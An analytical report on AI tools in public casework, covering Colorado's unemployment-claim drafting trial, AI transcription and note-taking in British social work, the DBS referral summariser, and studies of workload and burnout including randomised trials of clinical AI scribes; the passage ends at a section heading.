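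Arnold Ventures, a funder of the project, praises the evaluation in *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims* but still refers to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions". The trial found no such effect on drafting and did not measure how long decisions took. The project has since won a national award for AI pilots, which Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* attributes to its commitment to evidence and evaluation. The award seems deserved on those grounds, since few agencies would publish a null result about their own software. The vendors who demonstrated products during the project talked almost entirely about processing speed. The time savings British councils have reported from AI note-taking need the same caution where they rest on staff reports rather than measured times.

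### What a stronger model could change

A better model would probably write better first drafts of complex questionnaires. Editing those drafts used up the time the tool saved, so the lack of time savings is the result most likely to change. Unedited drafts might also become as good as the adjudicators' own work, and editing could then start to make them worse.

It is less obvious whether a stronger model would be better at noticing what is missing from a claim. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested this with 250 questions on Colorado's unemployment law, written with the same department's help. In 56% of them, the researchers withheld facts an adjudicator would need, so the right answer was that the claim could not be decided yet. All the models could consult the relevant law and the state's adjudication guide.

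| | Correct when the facts were complete | Recognised that facts were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist method | 89% | 89% |

These models are far more capable than Llama 3 8B, although newer ones have since replaced them. The prompt for the first three rows asked for a "clear determination", which probably discouraged the models from withholding a decision. When GPT 5.2 was told to withhold a decision if facts were missing, it did so, but it also withheld decisions on claims that were complete.

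The checklist method did better by splitting the work into three steps. The first lists the facts that the law and the guide require, the second looks for each fact in the claim, and the third reviews the result. The method ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had recognised only 8% of the incomplete claims by itself, so the procedure mattered more here than the choice of model. Turning a list of missing facts into a questionnaire would also take little more work. But Afane and colleagues tested decisions, not drafted questions, and made the incomplete claims by deleting facts from complete ones. Real claims are messier, because the claimant and the employer can contradict each other.

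Even a perfect draft could save only part of an adjudicator's time. If an adjudicator spends five minutes reading a claim and three minutes writing questions, the draft saves at most three minutes, minus the time it takes to read it. Skipping the claim would save more, but then nobody would be checking whether the draft contains the right questions. Ho and colleagues describe a Nevada tool that recommends decisions on unemployment appeals and reportedly cuts the work from several hours to five minutes. Officials there say a person reviews every recommendation, but five minutes leaves little time to check one against a hearing transcript and the evidence.

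The trial did not measure the largest possible time saving. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues had written on the Department of Labor's website that they hoped AI would reduce the back-and-forth that leaves some claimants waiting for weeks or months. A questionnaire that gets all the necessary information in one round could save far more time than writing the questionnaire faster. But the trial used old claims, so nobody sent out the new questions, and there were no replies to show whether a second round would have been necessary.

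## AI note-taking in British social work: time saved and errors left in the record

Researchers timed Colorado's adjudicators and found that a drafting tool saved them four seconds a claim. British councils have adopted AI note-taking based on much larger reported savings, often several hours a week, but many of those figures come from staff and managers rather than from timed measurements. In an October 2024 poll of 713 social workers, 21% had used AI tools for daily tasks (Stephenson and Samuel, *AI in social work*, 2025). By early 2026, 85 local authorities were using AI transcription tools in social care, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body (cited in CARE, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

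The adjudicators could check a draft by rereading the claim, but after a home visit a social worker often has only a recording and their own memory to check the draft against.

### One visit, from the recording to the file

In an invented example, a social worker visits a nine-year-old boy and his mother. With their agreement, she records the conversation with an app on her phone. The boy says that his mum and stepdad were fighting again on Sunday, and that he shut himself in his room with the dog. His mother says she is "dead on her feet". After the hour-long visit, speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a case note in the council's format. The social worker reads and edits the draft, then pastes it into the council's record system, where managers, other agencies and perhaps a judge will rely on it.

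The first type of error is mishearing. Transcription tools can do worse with people who have regional accents or speech impediments, or whose first language isn't English. One social worker told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the transcripts often included "gibberish", and CARE's page gives an example of a tool producing "fishfingers or flies or trees". Nonsense like that is easier to spot than a wrong name, and wrong names have reached children's files.

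The language model can also invent things. A social worker in the Ada study found that a draft "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never mentioned it. The worker deleted the passage before it reached the file. In the invented visit, the phrase "dead on her feet" could lead a model to make a similar error.

A case note has to leave out most of an hour's conversation, but the model sometimes keeps the wrong parts. Social workers described notes that mentioned the weather or somebody's pets when the important matter was a child's distress at their parents' arguments.

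The tool can also change the wording. Several social workers found the drafts "very academic and very formal". One called the way the tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. If "he cried when I asked about Sunday" becomes "the child presented as emotionally dysregulated", the new sentence isn't exactly false, but the next reader learns less about the boy, and he may not recognise himself if he asks for his file as an adult.

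The social worker can catch all of these errors fairly easily if she checks the draft in the car outside the house. By Thursday, after a dozen other conversations, she may no longer be sure whether the mother said anything about suicide. Reading a fluent draft may also alter the memory she is checking it against.

If the council keeps the transcript, the social worker can search it. A search would expose the invented suicidal thoughts, because the transcript doesn't mention any, but it wouldn't expose a mishearing, because the transcript contains the same mistake. To find an omission, she would have to read the whole transcript. An hour of talk at an ordinary 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, which would take most people more than half an hour to read. Replaying the recording would take the full hour.

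Notes written without AI also contain errors. A social worker who types up a visit in the evening relies on the same fading memory, with no transcript to help, and people in the Ada study said the tools captured information "they might otherwise forget". The tools may well make records more accurate on average. But someone who forgets part of a conversation usually leaves a gap in the file, which is less likely to lead to a mental health referral than a false sentence about suicide.

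### What 39 interviews can show

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its study, *Scribe and prejudice?*, in February 2026. The researchers conducted 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025 and covered 17 councils in England and Scotland. Most of the interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with senior managers and technical experts, as Oliver Bruff of the institute explained in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar held by a Scottish organisation concerned with children's care. (Some accounts describe all 39 as social workers.)

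Many of the social workers were enthusiastic about the AI tools. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one as saying, "I can't imagine doing my job without it." Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. People described working something like a nine-to-five day for the first time in years and no longer opening their laptops at weekends. Neurodivergent and disabled staff sometimes found the tools transformative.

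Social workers used the tools in several ways, according to a summary of the study by CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for adult social care. Some recorded the conversation and let the tool write the note, some recorded it but wrote their own report, and others never recorded anyone and dictated or typed their own notes into the tool afterwards. Many preferred to use the tools in meetings with other professionals, partly because some clients had bad memories of police interviews or had conditions such as paranoia that would make a recording distressing. Recording can also distort the visit itself, if a child says less because the phone is on the table.

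Checking varied just as much. Some social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before they pasted the note into the system. Others went through the draft line by line, which could take an hour, and a few of these said they saved no time.

None of the workers interviewed admitted to errors in their own records, and they were confident that they caught them. But several had seen errors in their colleagues' notes. One had found wrong names in a child's file and a passage about someone's cat. Those colleagues would presumably have been just as confident if interviewed. People don't know about the errors they miss, so workers' own accounts are close to useless for measuring the share of errors they catch.

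The interviews show that the tools make serious errors and that some of these reach official files, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Thirty-nine interviews could turn up these errors whether one note in ten is bad or one in a thousand. The researchers also chose people with experience of the tools, which probably left out many who had tried one and given up. Bruff said it was difficult to know how often errors occur because most evaluations cover a single council and focus on efficiency. Some better-resourced councils had done in-depth evaluations and involved people with experience of care.

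A council could measure the share of errors that social workers catch without much difficulty if it temporarily kept the recordings and first drafts. With everyone's consent, someone who was not on the visits could compare 100 recordings with the drafts and then with the filed notes. If the drafts contained 60 errors that matter and 15 of them remained in the filed notes, the social workers would have caught 75%. Making the same check on some visits that social workers wrote up without the tool would show whether it had made the records better or worse.

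### Who answers for the note

Every company and council in the study relied on the social worker to approve the note, and the workers accepted this as part of their professional duty. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reproduces the study's fourth finding, that workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools but differ widely over how reliable the tools are and what a proper check involves. BASW's 2025 guidance had similarly warned that accountability ultimately sat with the social worker, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*.

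The institute warned that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for the software's mistakes. Bruff said it was unclear who would be accountable if a false sentence led to a wrong decision about someone's care, and asked whether the companies that build the underlying models should share responsibility.

Holding workers responsible is defensible if they have the time and knowledge to do the check, but many had neither. The study summary in Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* stresses the lack of training and guidance, and some workers felt they had too little training to benefit from the tools. Workers also faced conflicting rules. Some councils banned the tools for statutory assessments, safeguarding and decisions about a person's mental capacity, while others encouraged using them for those tasks. Some police forces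 banned AI recording in joint meetings with social workers and children. One group of practitioners and managers thought the main risk was forgetting to press record, while another saw "loads and loads of risks".

Dumfries and Galloway, a rural council in southern Scotland, went further than most councils in overseeing its AI note-taking tool, Magic Notes. It made training compulsory for 1,100 staff but left use of the tool voluntary, and about 300 became regular users. Staff must edit every note before it goes into the system. Line managers also review records to make sure they are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. Checking whether a record looks AI-written is mostly a test of style. A note can sound like the social worker and still contain something the child never said, and removing signs of AI makes it harder for later readers to know they should be extra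 cautious. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, wants AI-generated records to be clearly identifiable to anyone who uses them to make a decision.

The check matters a great deal to people who use social care. For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at York and elsewhere gave each of 1,127 carers in England one of three descriptions of a care needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool produced a summary and the social worker checked it. The third matched the second but did not mention a check.

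Carers rated the AI version lower on nearly every measure of fairness when no check was mentioned. When a check was mentioned, they rated it higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering enough information to decide fairly, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The carers read only that a social worker had checked the summary, which could mean a two-minute skim or an hour of line-by-line reading, and a real client has no way to tell which their record received.

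### The hours that councils report

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* quotes Prime Minister Keir Starmer as saying that AI tools could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork. Several councils have reported similar or larger savings.

| Council | Reported or expected saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Swindon, adult social care | 63% of administrative time | A pilot, described in a government press release |
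| Dumfries and Galloway, adult support and protection | "Up to nine hours a week on average" | A pilot, using staff reports and council data |
| Lancashire | 225,000 hours a year | A trade article about Microsoft's AI |
| Worcestershire | 20% to 30% of social workers' time | A forecast made alongside job cuts |

The Swindon result is the most detailed. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that the time to write up a Care Act assessment, which establishes what support an adult needs, fell from 4 hours to 1.5. This is a 62.5% cut, so the headline 63% probably describes the writing alone. The press release omits how many assessments Swindon timed, whether staff estimated the hours from memory, and whether the 1.5 hours include checking the draft. If they don't, an hour of checking would reduce the saving from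 2.5 hours to 1.5.

The average assessment conversation in Swindon also fell, from 90 minutes to 30. The press release presents this as a benefit, but the tool is supposed to protect time for conversation. Some of the lost hour may have been silence while the social worker took notes. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that some staff put the time lost to manual recording in complex meetings at 30% to 40%. Even at 40%, note-taking would account for only 36 of the original 90 minutes, leaving 24 minutes of the reduction unexplained. Perhaps the pilot included simpler cases, which would also partly explain the faster write-ups, or perhaps social workers asked less.

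Potter (2026), in *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually*, reports Lancashire's figure of 225,000 hours saved a year, which is best treated as a claim about a product. A full-time employee works roughly 1,600 hours a year after holidays, so the figure equals the working time of about 140 people. A saving that large should show up in waiting lists or overtime, which would be better evidence than the total.

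Researchers have run randomised trials of similar tools for doctors, but the British social care figures in the table come from pilots, a forecast and a trade article. In March 2026 the government opened a call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), and wrote that it had "limited information" on how councils were using the technology.

### How checking changes the saving

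If a note takes an hour to write by hand, a social worker who skims the AI draft for two minutes saves 58 minutes, while one who spends an hour checking it line by line saves nothing. The interviews suggest that social workers span roughly this whole range.

An average saving therefore combines time saved by the tool with time workers saved by not checking. A council that counts only hours would rate the worker who skims as its most successful user. One social worker in the Ada study said her team usually discussed how much time the tool had saved, not quality. The institute found current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

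The savings may still be real. A social worker who types slowly or has dyslexia might save half an hour on a note even after checking it thoroughly. A council could find out how common this is by recording checking time and the errors left in the filed notes. These records would also show roughly when longer checks stop catching more errors.

The time saved may not give families more time with staff. In Dumfries and Galloway, children and families staff had been working an average of nine unpaid hours a week and spending about a third of their time on administration. The adult team in the pilot saved up to nine hours. If other teams saved as much, they might use all of it to cut their unpaid hours, which would improve their lives and perhaps make them more likely to stay in the job.

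Morgan said the tool was not meant to save money and that the council would not use the time saved to give staff more cases. He also planned to wait until the tool had been in full use for a year, then repeat the council's original study of how staff spend their week. Changes in staffing and demand would weaken a before-and-after comparison, but it would include the time staff spend checking the tool's output along with the rest of their work.

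Another manager in the Ada study wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. A social worker reported seeing four times as many people a month, and others had cleared their backlogs. For someone who has waited months for an assessment, a shorter queue may be the most valuable use of the saved time. But every extra visit produces another draft to check, so a council that uses all the saved time for visits gives its staff more checking and no extra time to do it. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), a member of the institute's staff, raises the risk of higher caseloads.

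### Whether writing the note is part of the work

Social workers do some of their thinking while writing. To write up the invented visit, the social worker has to decide whether the fight on Sunday belongs with two earlier incidents or was something new. She may begin a sentence about the stepfather having moved out and remember that his work boots were in the hall. With a finished draft, she only has to check whether anything in the text is wrong. The draft doesn't include the boots because nobody mentioned them aloud, so checking it may not remind her of them.

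Social workers in the Ada study had a similar worry, that the tools took away their professional judgement and their voice. One thought a transcript would be of little use because her casual conversations with people jumped around. The order and emphasis in her notes came from her, and a summary of the words alone would lose them.

The reply is that typing also gets in the way of thinking, and at a worse moment, because a social worker who is writing while a child talks may miss the child's expression. Many interviewees felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes or look at a laptop. One used the time she saved to message children asking about their day at school, beyond the contact the law required. Morgan said supervision sessions used to stop whenever somebody had to write down an action, but now ran without interruption.

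Both arguments can be right because they concern different parts of the job. A social worker using the tool may notice more during the visit but reflect less on it afterwards. All the evidence on both sides comes from people describing their own work, and nobody in these sources has compared the resulting decisions.

Some social workers already keep much of both benefits by recording the conversation, giving it their full attention, and writing the report themselves with the transcript to hand. This saves less time, which may be why councils do not advertise it. The loss of reflection would also matter less for the minutes of a team meeting than for an assessment that could lead to a child's removal, which needs a great deal of thought. On this argument, councils that ban the tools for statutory assessments have set about the right limit, but long assessments also offer the largest time savings,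 including Swindon's 2.5 hours.

### National guidance, and 22 posts in Worcestershire

For years social workers had little national guidance on using AI. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, research for the regulator Social Work England, found that the lack of a national framework left staff and employers unsure what was acceptable. The government-commissioned National Workload Action Group produced a report, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, but no specific resources on using AI, because the technology was changing so quickly.

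On 20 November 2026 the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care jointly published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*. It covers children's and adults' services in England and sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. It is aimed mainly at councils and comes with a quick guide for practitioners. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use", which places more responsibility on employers than BASW's warning did.

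The guidance is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duty, and the two departments expect to add to it. The Department of Health and Social Care is also paying for work to identify new uses and risks of AI in adult care. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports on the project's discussions with suppliers and councils in July and August.

Three days before the guidance appeared, *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) cited a BBC report that Worcestershire County Council was consulting on removing 22 full-time equivalent posts from children's and adult social care, with AI taking on the administrative work. The council faces a £98 million budget gap next year. Social workers would use Beam Notes, a transcription tool, which could free 20% to 30% of their time. The union Unison said the posts were "critical to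 safeguarding". The deputy leader, Adam Kent, said AI was a way of transforming services rather than removing staff.

By the council's own forecast, replacing the hours of 22 full-time staff would take all the time the tool frees for 73 to 110 social workers (22 ÷ 0.30 and 22 ÷ 0.20). Those hours could not also go to families, or to checking drafts if the forecast doesn't already account for checking time. The hours may not be interchangeable either. If the posts include administrative support, part of the work will be booking meetings and chasing schools for reports, which a transcription tool does not do. In Dumfries and Galloway, by contrast, Morgan wanted more administrative staff but could not afford them without cutting frontline posts, so he turned to the tool instead.

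Job cuts also make it harder for a council to let social workers go back to writing their own notes if the AI drafts prove unreliable. A council that has already cut posts therefore has a reason to hope that checking the drafts is quick.

### Summaries of people referred for barring

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, uses a related tool on documents instead of conversations. Employers in these fields have a legal duty to refer staff who may pose a risk. Referrals go first to about 16 triage caseworkers, and the software writes them a summary of the evidence. The DBS published a transparency record for the software in October 2026. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length.

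The tool searches the referral's documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes a summary from them, with a citation for each point. Another model describes any images. When the caseworker first opens the case, the tool automatically attaches the summary. Caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision.

Their check is easier than the social worker's in one respect, because they can click on a citation, even months later, and see whether the document supports the sentence without relying on memory. Automated checks also test whether the summary follows from the passages that the search found. As Illingworth points out, neither kind of check reveals a passage that the search missed. A summary can omit the most serious page in the file even if every citation is accurate. The caseworker will find that page only by reading the documents, and the summary is already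 available before they start. By contrast, hotline screeners in Allegheny County and screening teams in Douglas County were meant to reach their own view before they saw a score.

The DBS lists "user over reliance" among the tool's risks. Its remedies are training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that these amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. This is a little unfair, because the DBS also plans to sample cases for quality, which can find errors that a caseworker missed. How many errors it finds will depend on whether the reviewers read the original documents or start from the same summary.

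The team handles about 1,200 cases a month, or 75 per caseworker. That is three or four a day, which leaves about two hours per case if caseworkers do nothing else. Two hours is enough to read many files properly. But if caseworkers read every file in full, the summary can save time only by helping them find information in it. If it saves much more time than that, they are probably not reading some of the evidence.

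Before the launch, the DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on roughly 140 real cases. Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. Even a perfect result on 140 cases would not rule out rare but serious mistakes. If the tool left out something crucial in 1% of cases, there would be about a 24% chance (0.99^140) that none of the 140 had such an omission. At 1,200 cases a month, a 1% rate would affect 12 referrals.

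When the DBS intends to bar someone, it sends them a letter with the evidence and gives them eight weeks to reply, so a person wrongly accused in a summary has a chance to correct it. But if a caseworker closes a referral because the summary missed a page, the person referred has no reason to complain, and the error will probably be found only if the case is in the quality sample.

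## Workload and burnout: when automation relieves staff and when it adds to the strain

Caseworkers at the Disclosure and Barring Service now find a summary waiting when they open a referral. Checking it may be quicker than reading the whole file, but it isn't necessarily less tiring. A tool can save hours but make the remaining ones harder, or make a job more bearable without saving any time. Burnout, meaning lasting exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of effectiveness caused by work, depends on more than the number of hours worked.

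### The work a tool leaves behind

Much of the theory comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose reasoning Green borrowed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to industrial plant operators and pilots when computers take over the controls. Caseworkers read about families instead of watching dials, so her points are predictions when applied to casework.

The most basic change is that staff monitor work they used to do. An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps track of its state, and might arrive half an hour before a shift to learn it. Someone who only monitors the plant doesn't have this knowledge and must work out what is happening when something looks wrong. Similarly, a social worker who approves a drafted assessment may have to read the draft and also work out how the facts about a family fit together, as she would if she were writing it herself.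 Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

Automation also tends to take the easy tasks and leave people with whatever the designer could not automate. Suppose an adjudicator spends each day on 15 routine claims at 10 minutes each and five disputed claims at an hour each, a total of 7.5 hours. If software takes over the routine claims and the agency fills the gap with disputed ones, the adjudicator handles 7.5 disputed claims a day. The hours are the same, but the adjudicator no longer has easy claims between the hard ones. A manager who counts closed claims would see output fall from 20 a day to 7.5. Some adjudicators would welcome the change, since routine work is tedious. But the temporary staff who took over the cases Robodebt's software could not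 settle had little experience.

Rare errors are hard to watch for. Experiments going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because, as Bainbridge put it, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A social worker can likewise tick a box to confirm she has read a draft without noticing what it says. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error and she checks 15 a week, she will see a serious error about once every seven weeks. Reading is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to her. Rarity also can't be the only reason people miss errors, because the advisers in Los Angeles grew no warier of a chatbot that was often wrong.

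Skills fade without practice, and people develop them by using them and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Screeners who joined Allegheny County's hotline after it introduced the risk score are one such generation. Their lack of practice could add to strain as well as errors, because they must take over when the tool fails, often on an unusual case. Bainbridge argued that an operator in that position needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

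Workers remain responsible for an automated process but have less control over it. Bainbridge called monitoring one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to learn or maintain the skills it requires. At one automated plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She also cites a preliminary 1979 study in which operators with more control over the process had less stress and better health. This is only a correlation, but it suggests why Robodebt's officers, who could see errors but had no authority to fix them, found the work so hard. British social workers can at least rewrite an AI-drafted note if they have time.

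Finally, the agency may use up the saved time by adding cases or, as Worcestershire proposes, by cutting posts. Eichler reports that the 22 social care posts at risk there are part of a plan to cut the equivalent of 100 jobs across the council. According to CASCAIDr, there is almost no systematic evidence on how AI note-taking affects workload targets.

### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire people fill out after a task. They rate the task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed.

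The NASA-TLX measures the workload of a single task, not of a whole week. A social worker could rate each note as much easier to write and still end the week more tired because she wrote twice as many. The questionnaire also can't show why effort fell. Someone who pastes an unread draft into the file will report very little effort, so a low score may mean that the tool is good or that the worker has stopped checking.

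The best-known measure of burnout is the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Respondents rate how often they have certain feelings about their work, such as being emotionally drained, and get separate scores for exhaustion, detachment and personal accomplishment. The inventory covers the whole job, an advantage over the NASA-TLX, but it doesn't identify the cause of burnout. If exhaustion rises after a council installs new software, the cause may be the software, a bad winter or a new manager. Surveys also leave out people who were exhausted enough to resign, so average burnout can fall because the worst-affected staff have left.

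*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 health workers. None used the full Maslach Burnout Inventory, and most of those that measured burnout used shorter scales or a single question. None used a validated questionnaire to measure the burden of checking AI output, although the idea that AI moves effort from writing to checking is central to the debate. The Los Angeles chatbot experiment came fairly close to measuring this burden among caseworkers, with a question about mental effort.

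### Caseworkers: hours counted, burnout not

We found no study that measured burnout or staff turnover among caseworkers before and after they received an AI tool. British pilots were small and mostly reported time use, usually based on staff estimates.

Swindon's 63% cut in administrative time came from a trial in which 19 social workers and one other member of staff used the tool in 184 meetings between April and July 2024, according to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services*. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes a pilot with 20 staff in children's services. Practitioners reported saving about 11 hours a week, and weekly administrative time fell by 46%. If both figures describe the same people, they were spending about 24 hours a week on administration before the pilot, or nearly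 two-thirds of a 37-hour week. That is possible, but the share in Dumfries and Galloway was about a third.

Social workers in Kingston reported that notes and assessments took 50% to 60% less time, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. Transcripts were more than 96% accurate, against a target of 85%. If accuracy was measured by word, the transcript of an hour-long, 9,000-word conversation could contain up to 360 wrong words. Most would be harmless, but the social worker has to find the few harmful ones.

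The closest thing to evidence on wellbeing comes from interviews. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports on a study of Swindon, Barnet and Camden that included 11 in-depth interviews. One practitioner said that finishing assessments quickly had made a tangible difference to their workload and wellbeing. However, pilots tend to attract people who want the tool to work.

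Workforce surveys also rely on self-reports, and they mostly record what staff hope AI will do. The 2025 research for Social Work England included a survey of 155 frontline social workers. *The problem of AI use in social work with children and families*, an August 2026 article by Carey and Singh, reports that many of them believed AI could reduce bureaucracy and give them more time with families. Staff commonly had no formal preparation for using it. The article gives no burnout figures from the survey.

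Councils could fill this gap cheaply by adding a burnout scale to the staff surveys they already run and comparing teams that get a tool early with teams that get it later. But Parker notes that councils are under pressure to adopt the tools quickly because their resources are stretched.

### Doctors with AI scribes

The closest good evidence comes from outside social services. Doctors use similar tools, called AI scribes, to turn a consultation into a draft note.

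*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial in Los Angeles that randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or no scribe. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a Wisconsin trial in which 66 clinicians started using a scribe in three randomly chosen waves. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers try two products in random order. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a larger, non-randomised study that compared more than 1,800 scribe users at five American hospitals with 6,770 clinicians who had no scribe.

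| Study | Time | Exhaustion or burnout |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | 9.5% less time in notes with Nabla, no clear change with Copilot | Lower exhaustion with Copilot; a similar fall with Nabla narrowly missed significance |
| Afshar and Baumann | About 20 minutes a day less in notes, no clear change in after-hours work | High exhaustion in 35% of clinicians with the scribe, 56% without |
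| Chowdhury and colleagues | One product saved 3 minutes a day more than the other | Fell with both products, but no group went without a scribe |
| Mass General Brigham | 16 minutes a day less documentation, no change in after-hours work | Not reported |

These savings are far smaller than the ones British councils report. Sixteen minutes a day is 80 minutes over a five-day week, while Somerset's practitioners reported saving 11 hours. Social workers write longer documents, so they may have more to save. But the American studies took their times from computer logs, and some had a comparison group. Doctors in Los Angeles also used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which would dilute any effect.

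The relief seems to come from something besides saved time. Copilot saved the Los Angeles doctors no measurable time, yet they rated their task load about 40 points lower on a 400-point scale than doctors without a scribe. The leaders of the five-hospital study thought such modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain the drops in burnout that others had found. Perhaps listening to a patient is less tiring without typing. In Wisconsin, clinicians interviewed after the trial described more focus on the patient and less stress. Colorado's adjudicators also liked a tool that saved them only four seconds a claim.

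Expectation may explain some of the improvement. Doctors know whether software is writing their notes, and those who volunteer for a scribe and then get one have reason to feel better. The Los Angeles trial's main outcome was time in notes, and its report says the burnout results need confirmation in larger trials. In Wisconsin, exhaustion and detachment fell but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to a summary by Consultant360. A scribe may remove a draining task without making the rest of the job more satisfying.

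Studies with no comparison group are harder to interpret. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* had none, and found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. Some of that drop may be due to novelty. But the Wisconsin trial found an even larger difference in high exhaustion, so the missing comparison group did not necessarily inflate the result.

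Gong and colleagues combined three such before-and-after studies and found that scribes roughly halved the odds of burnout (an odds ratio of 0.47). Their prediction interval, the range in which the effect at a new site would probably fall, ran from 0.06 to 3.82. At a hospital where half the staff had burnout, the average effect would bring the share down to 32%, but the interval covers anything from 6% to 79%. Three studies are too few to predict what would happen at the next hospital, let alone in a social work team.

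Other medical tools sometimes added to the load. In a children's emergency department, workload scores on the NASA-TLX rose from 43 to 57 with an AI system that raised alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Radiologists in Germany took 23.1 minutes to read a prostate scan with AI detection software, up from 15.7, though their workload scores did not change significantly. A scribe takes over a task the doctor already had to do, while an alert or a second reading gives the doctor one more thing to consider. Risk scores and fraud flags are more like alerts, but whether a tool adds to the load also depends on its design. A tool that guided decisions about massive blood transfusions lowered workload scores from 64.5 to 57.1, and Colorado's screening meetings did not get longer when teams had a risk score.

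### Whether office work shrinks or grows

A doctor's appointments limit how much extra work can fill the time saved. At the five hospitals, clinicians with a scribe had half a visit more each week, which would take only a small part of the 80 minutes. Many office workers have no such limit, and two lines of research outside social services have produced conflicting findings about how they use the time.

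Immorlica (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, reports a six-month randomised experiment with Microsoft's Copilot assistant at 66 large firms. People who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% reduction. The average saving was 1.3 hours across everyone offered the tool, including those who seldom opened it. Time in meetings did not change significantly. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms and finds that users completed documents 12% faster. They answered as many email conversations as their colleagues, so they weren't saving time by ignoring messages.

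Microsoft ran the experiment on its own product, though random assignment protects against many of the ways a pilot can make a tool look better than it is. The bigger limitation is that the software logs recorded only particular activities, so they can show that people spent less time on email but not whether they went home earlier.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found nearly the opposite during eight months at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Ye observed staff on site, and the two conducted more than 40 interviews. Their article, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership as *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describes employees who took on tasks that used to be other people's, sent prompts during lunch and kept several pieces of work going at once. One engineer said, "You just work the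 same amount or even more." The company did not require employees to use AI.

Some of the extra work fell to engineers, who had to review and correct code that product managers and designers had begun writing with AI. In a social work team, this reviewing would probably fall to supervisors, who would have more AI-drafted records to read and could not tell from the text how carefully anyone had checked them.

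Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group, and people at a growing technology firm might have become busier anyway. They studied work habits and did not report burnout scores. The two findings are compatible, because someone can spend an hour less on email and fill that hour with other work. Ye told Counts in an interview for the university that extra effort can become "standard performance" as expectations reset.

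Caseworkers are less free than software engineers to take on extra work, because managers allocate cases and the law sets many of the tasks. Expectations of caseworkers would therefore rise mainly if managers came to think one person could hold more cases, which an agency can control if it chooses to. The Wisconsin health system cut costs by $4.4 million by reducing the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, rather than by increasing workloads.

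### How strain would reach clients

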